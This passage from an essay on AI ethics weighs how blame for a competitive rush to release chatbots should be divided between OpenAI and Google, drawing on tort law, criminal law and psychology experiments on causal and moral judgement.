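| Separate score before the new evidence | 30 | 40 | 30 | 100 |
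| Share before | 30% | 40% | 30% | 100% |
| Separate score after the new evidence | 30 | 90 | 30 | 150 |
| Share after | 20% | 60% | 20% | 100% |

OpenAI's share has fallen by a third, although the critic has learned nothing new about OpenAI. If a fourth company had also joined the rush, with a score of 50, the total would rise to 200 and OpenAI's share would fall from 20 to 15 per cent. OpenAI would therefore look better the more companies ChatGPT provoked into haste and the more careless they were. If anything, it ought to look worse, since it would have helped to set off a bigger rush.

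A company's share of the blame doesn't show how bad its conduct was. Two children who steal a biscuit together would each have half the blame for the theft, while three men who commit a murder together would each have only a third. Shares can still be useful for comparing companies, and a regulator with time for only one investigation might reasonably begin with the company that has the largest.

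Some evidence about Google should change OpenAI's separate score. If Google had already planned to open Bard to the public in March 2023, ChatGPT would have made less difference and OpenAI would be less to blame. If OpenAI knew when it launched ChatGPT in November that Google was close to abandoning its caution, its score should go up. Evidence that Google's leaders had read their reviewers' recommendation to block Bard and ignored it would make Google look worse but should not change OpenAI's score, because OpenAI could not have known at launch what Google's leaders would read the following spring.

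The same goes for Google's excuses. A butcher who sells old meat because a competitor has undercut him is no less to blame if the competitor cut prices out of spite. Either way, he loses the same customers and has the same choices. Google can point to the pressure from ChatGPT, but showing that OpenAI was careless doesn't reduce Google's own blame.

### Why courts divide damages

When two careless drivers injure a cyclist, a court may order one to pay 60 per cent of the damages and the other 40 per cent. This division might seem to show that responsibility comes in a fixed amount.

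But a judge divides the damages because the cyclist has lost a fixed amount of money. If he lost £100,000 and each driver paid all of it, he would receive twice what he lost. The payments have to add up to £100,000, however badly the drivers behaved. Blame has no fixed total, so blaming one driver severely doesn't require blaming the other less.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people who jointly cause a harm are usually "jointly and severally" liable, which means that the victim can legally recover the full amount from any one of them. If one of two careless drivers pays for a £100,000 loss, he can then try to recover the other's share. If the other driver is bankrupt, the first may end up paying the entire amount, although this doesn't make him any more careless. Many American states have limited this rule, mostly because it seemed unfair to make a slightly careless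 defendant pay the share of a very careless one who had no money.

Judges divide damages according to how much each person was at fault and sometimes how strongly each person's act contributed to the harm. The English statute on the subject requires judges to consider "the extent of that person's responsibility for the damage in question". A judge can do this by assessing each person's responsibility separately and then dividing the bill in proportion, as the critic did when turning scores into shares. The statute therefore doesn't prove that the law regards responsibility as divisible, though a defender of OpenAI could quote it as proof.

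Criminal courts don't split a fixed punishment among offenders. When two men beat someone to death together, each can be guilty of murder, and the judge doesn't halve their sentences because there were two of them.

Public criticism also penalizes companies, and these penalties add up. If every company involved in a small harm lost customers as though it had acted alone, the total penalty might be far out of proportion to the harm. This is a reason to limit boycotts and fines, but critics can still say exactly what each company did wrong.

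### Experiments on ordinary judgement

Perhaps ordinary people do think that a later free choice takes the blame away from an earlier one, whatever philosophers think. Hart and Honoré's only evidence that their rule matches ordinary thinking was their own sense of how people talk. *Commonsense causation in the law* (Summers, 2018) compares their claims with psychologists' later experiments. The researchers typically give people short stories, vary a detail, and ask how much a particular person or event caused the outcome.

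Summers concludes that Hart and Honoré were largely right that people pick out abnormal events and voluntary human acts as causes. The psychologists McClure and colleagues (2007) tested Hart and Honoré's story of the bracken fire. Participants rated a person who fanned the flames as more of a cause than a wind that did the same thing, and a person who started the fire as more of a cause than lightning.

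Hilton, McClure and Sutton (2010) looked at longer chains of events, in stories about a car, an avalanche and a train. When all the events were physical, participants tended to choose the most recent one as the explanation. When an earlier event was a human act, they traced the outcome back to that act through the physical events that followed. They were also more likely to choose a cause if they thought it was sufficient for the outcome, which resembles one of Gewirth's two reasons for his principle.

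The rush, however, began and ended with human choices, a situation closer to the one Lagnado and Channon (2008) studied. They varied whether each event was intentional and where it came in the sequence, and asked participants to rate both cause and blame. Participants gave intentional acts higher ratings than unintentional acts or physical events, and later events higher ratings than earlier ones. In another experiment, participants also gave higher ratings to acts whose results were easier to foresee.

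On that evidence, people would probably blame Google more than OpenAI, because Google chose later and could better foresee Bard's faults. But the finding about foreseeability also suggests that people would blame OpenAI more if they learned what its researchers had written in 2019 about competition and safety. Higher blame ratings for Google would not by themselves show that participants would lower their ratings for OpenAI.

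Breaking a rule can make people see someone as more of a cause of a bad outcome. Knobe and Fraser (2008) gave eighteen people a story about a university department where a receptionist keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants may take them, but professors are supposed to buy their own, although in practice both take them. One morning Professor Smith and an assistant each take a pen, and later the receptionist has none left when she needs to write down an important message. Participants rated how far each had caused the problem, from −3 ("not at all") to 3 ("fully"). The professor's average was 2.2 and the assistant's was −1.2.

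Participants were right not to blame the assistant, who had done nothing wrong. But they also denied that she had caused the problem, even though it wouldn't have happened if she hadn't taken a pen. When people say that Google caused the rush and OpenAI did not, they may similarly mean only that Google broke a rule and OpenAI didn't. That would assume OpenAI was not at fault, which is the question in dispute.

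Kominsky and colleagues (2015) found that participants rated one person in a story as less of a cause when the other person broke a norm, even though the first person's actions were the same in both versions. They called this "causal superseding", and it appeared when the outcome needed both people's acts.

Kominsky and colleagues proposed that people who see a wrong act imagine how things would have gone without it, rather than sharing out a fixed quantity. If the second person had behaved properly, the first person's act would have done no harm, so the first act seems less sufficient to cause the harm. A defender of OpenAI can rightly say that ChatGPT would not have led to a careless Bard if Google had behaved well. But that was true before anyone knew how badly Google had behaved, so learning that Google behaved worse than expected is no reason to lower OpenAI's blame further.

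Summers also describes emerging evidence that, when someone has done something morally wrong, people's judgements of blame may affect what they call a cause. This would be a problem for the defence that OpenAI is not to blame because the rush was not its doing. If people call the rush Google's doing because they already blame Google, their opinion about its cause can't support a conclusion about blame.

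Wording may also affect the results, since participants may take "Who caused the problem?" to mean "Whose fault was it?" Summers mentions that psychologists have worried about this and tried to design their studies to account for it. The studies also typically ask about individuals, and participants may think differently about companies, which most people expect to respond to their competitors.

### People who act through others

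Economists have studied the same tendency with real money. Coffman (2011) ran laboratory experiments in which a player could keep money from a poorer player, and a third person could punish him for it. Punishers were more lenient when the money passed through an intermediary, even if the intermediary was entirely passive and even though using one left the poorer player with less.

A passive intermediary makes no free choice, so it cannot take over anyone's responsibility. The leniency in Coffman's experiments therefore looks like a mistake, in which people seem less guilty because they are slightly removed from the victim.

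Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) gave the intermediary a choice. In groups of four, one player could divide twenty points equally, give nine each to himself and a second player and one each to the other two, or leave the decision to the second player. One of the other two could then pay to take points from the rest of the group. When the first player delegated and the second chose the unfair division, the second received most of the punishment. Players apparently expected this, because the threat of punishment gave them a strong motive to delegate.

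There is a case for what the punishers did. Bartling and Fischbacher proposed measuring a player's responsibility by how much his choice raised the probability of the unfair outcome, and they found that this predicted punishment better than the outcome or the player's intentions did. Suppose, hypothetically, that half of the second players would choose the unfair division. A first player who chooses it himself raises its probability from 0 to 100 per cent, while one who delegates raises it only to 50 per cent. A second player who then chooses it raises the probability from 50 to 100 per cent.

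The measure can be applied to the rush, using the guesses that gave a chance of one in forty when OpenAI launched ChatGPT and assuming there would otherwise have been no rush.

- OpenAI's launch raised the chance of a rush from 0 to 2.5 per cent.
- ChatGPT's popularity with the public raised it to 25 per cent.
- Google's decision to respond with a release raised it to 50 per cent.
- Google's decision to relax its checks made the rush certain.

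Google's two decisions account for 75 of the 100 points and OpenAI's launch for 2.5. The points always add up to 100, so in one sense the measure divides a fixed total. But OpenAI's points depend on how likely Google's conduct was when ChatGPT came out, and would not change if that conduct turned out to be worse. Bartling and Fischbacher's measure is therefore fairer to the initiator than shares of blame are, and harder for the initiator to exploit.

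How much someone raised the chance of an outcome is still a poor measure of their blame for it. Suppose a man loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points the gun at a stranger and pulls the trigger. He raises the chance of the stranger's death by about 17 percentage points. If the gun fires, nobody would treat him as only one-sixth to blame. He is to blame for taking a risk he had no right to take. The measure better reflects how much control someone had over an outcome, and OpenAI plainly had much less control over Bard than Google did.

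These experiments resemble OpenAI's relationship with Microsoft more than its relationship with Google. OpenAI could share in the benefits of Bing chat while Microsoft took most of the criticism for the chatbot's behaviour, though nothing suggests that OpenAI planned it that way. The feeling that OpenAI is not to blame because Microsoft's name is on the product may reflect the same leniency that Coffman's punishers readily showed people who acted through an intermediary.

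### Whether the last decider attracts too much blame

The last person to make a choice often deserves the most blame, because he usually knows more about the harm than anyone before him and can prevent it by not going ahead. Google had its own employees' reports of Bard's dangerous advice, whereas OpenAI had never seen Bard. Someone who blames Google more for that reason is judging what each company knew and could do. However, participants in Lagnado and Channon's experiments gave later events higher ratings overall, and coming later is not in itself a reason for blame.

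One way to separate the two is to replace the later person with something that can't be guilty. Suppose a camper leaves a fire smouldering in dry woods. In one version, there is a one-in-ten chance that the wind will revive it, and in the other, a one-in-ten chance that a vandal will. The forest burns down in both. If people respond as they did to the bracken fire, they will see the vandal as more of a cause than the wind, and many will probably think better of the camper in the second version, even though the camper took the same risk in both.

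A defender can say that this is not a bias, because people are entitled to assume that others will behave decently, and life would be intolerable if everyone had to guard against every vandal as they guard against the weather. That is a good point, but it is much weaker when the camper could put the fire out with a few pints of water and knows that vandals visit the woods every weekend.

OpenAI had some reason to trust Google, which had kept its chatbots from the public for years. This counts in OpenAI's favour whatever Google did later. If Google had released Bard only after its reviewers were satisfied, OpenAI would have been lucky, but the risk it took in November 2022 would have been the same.
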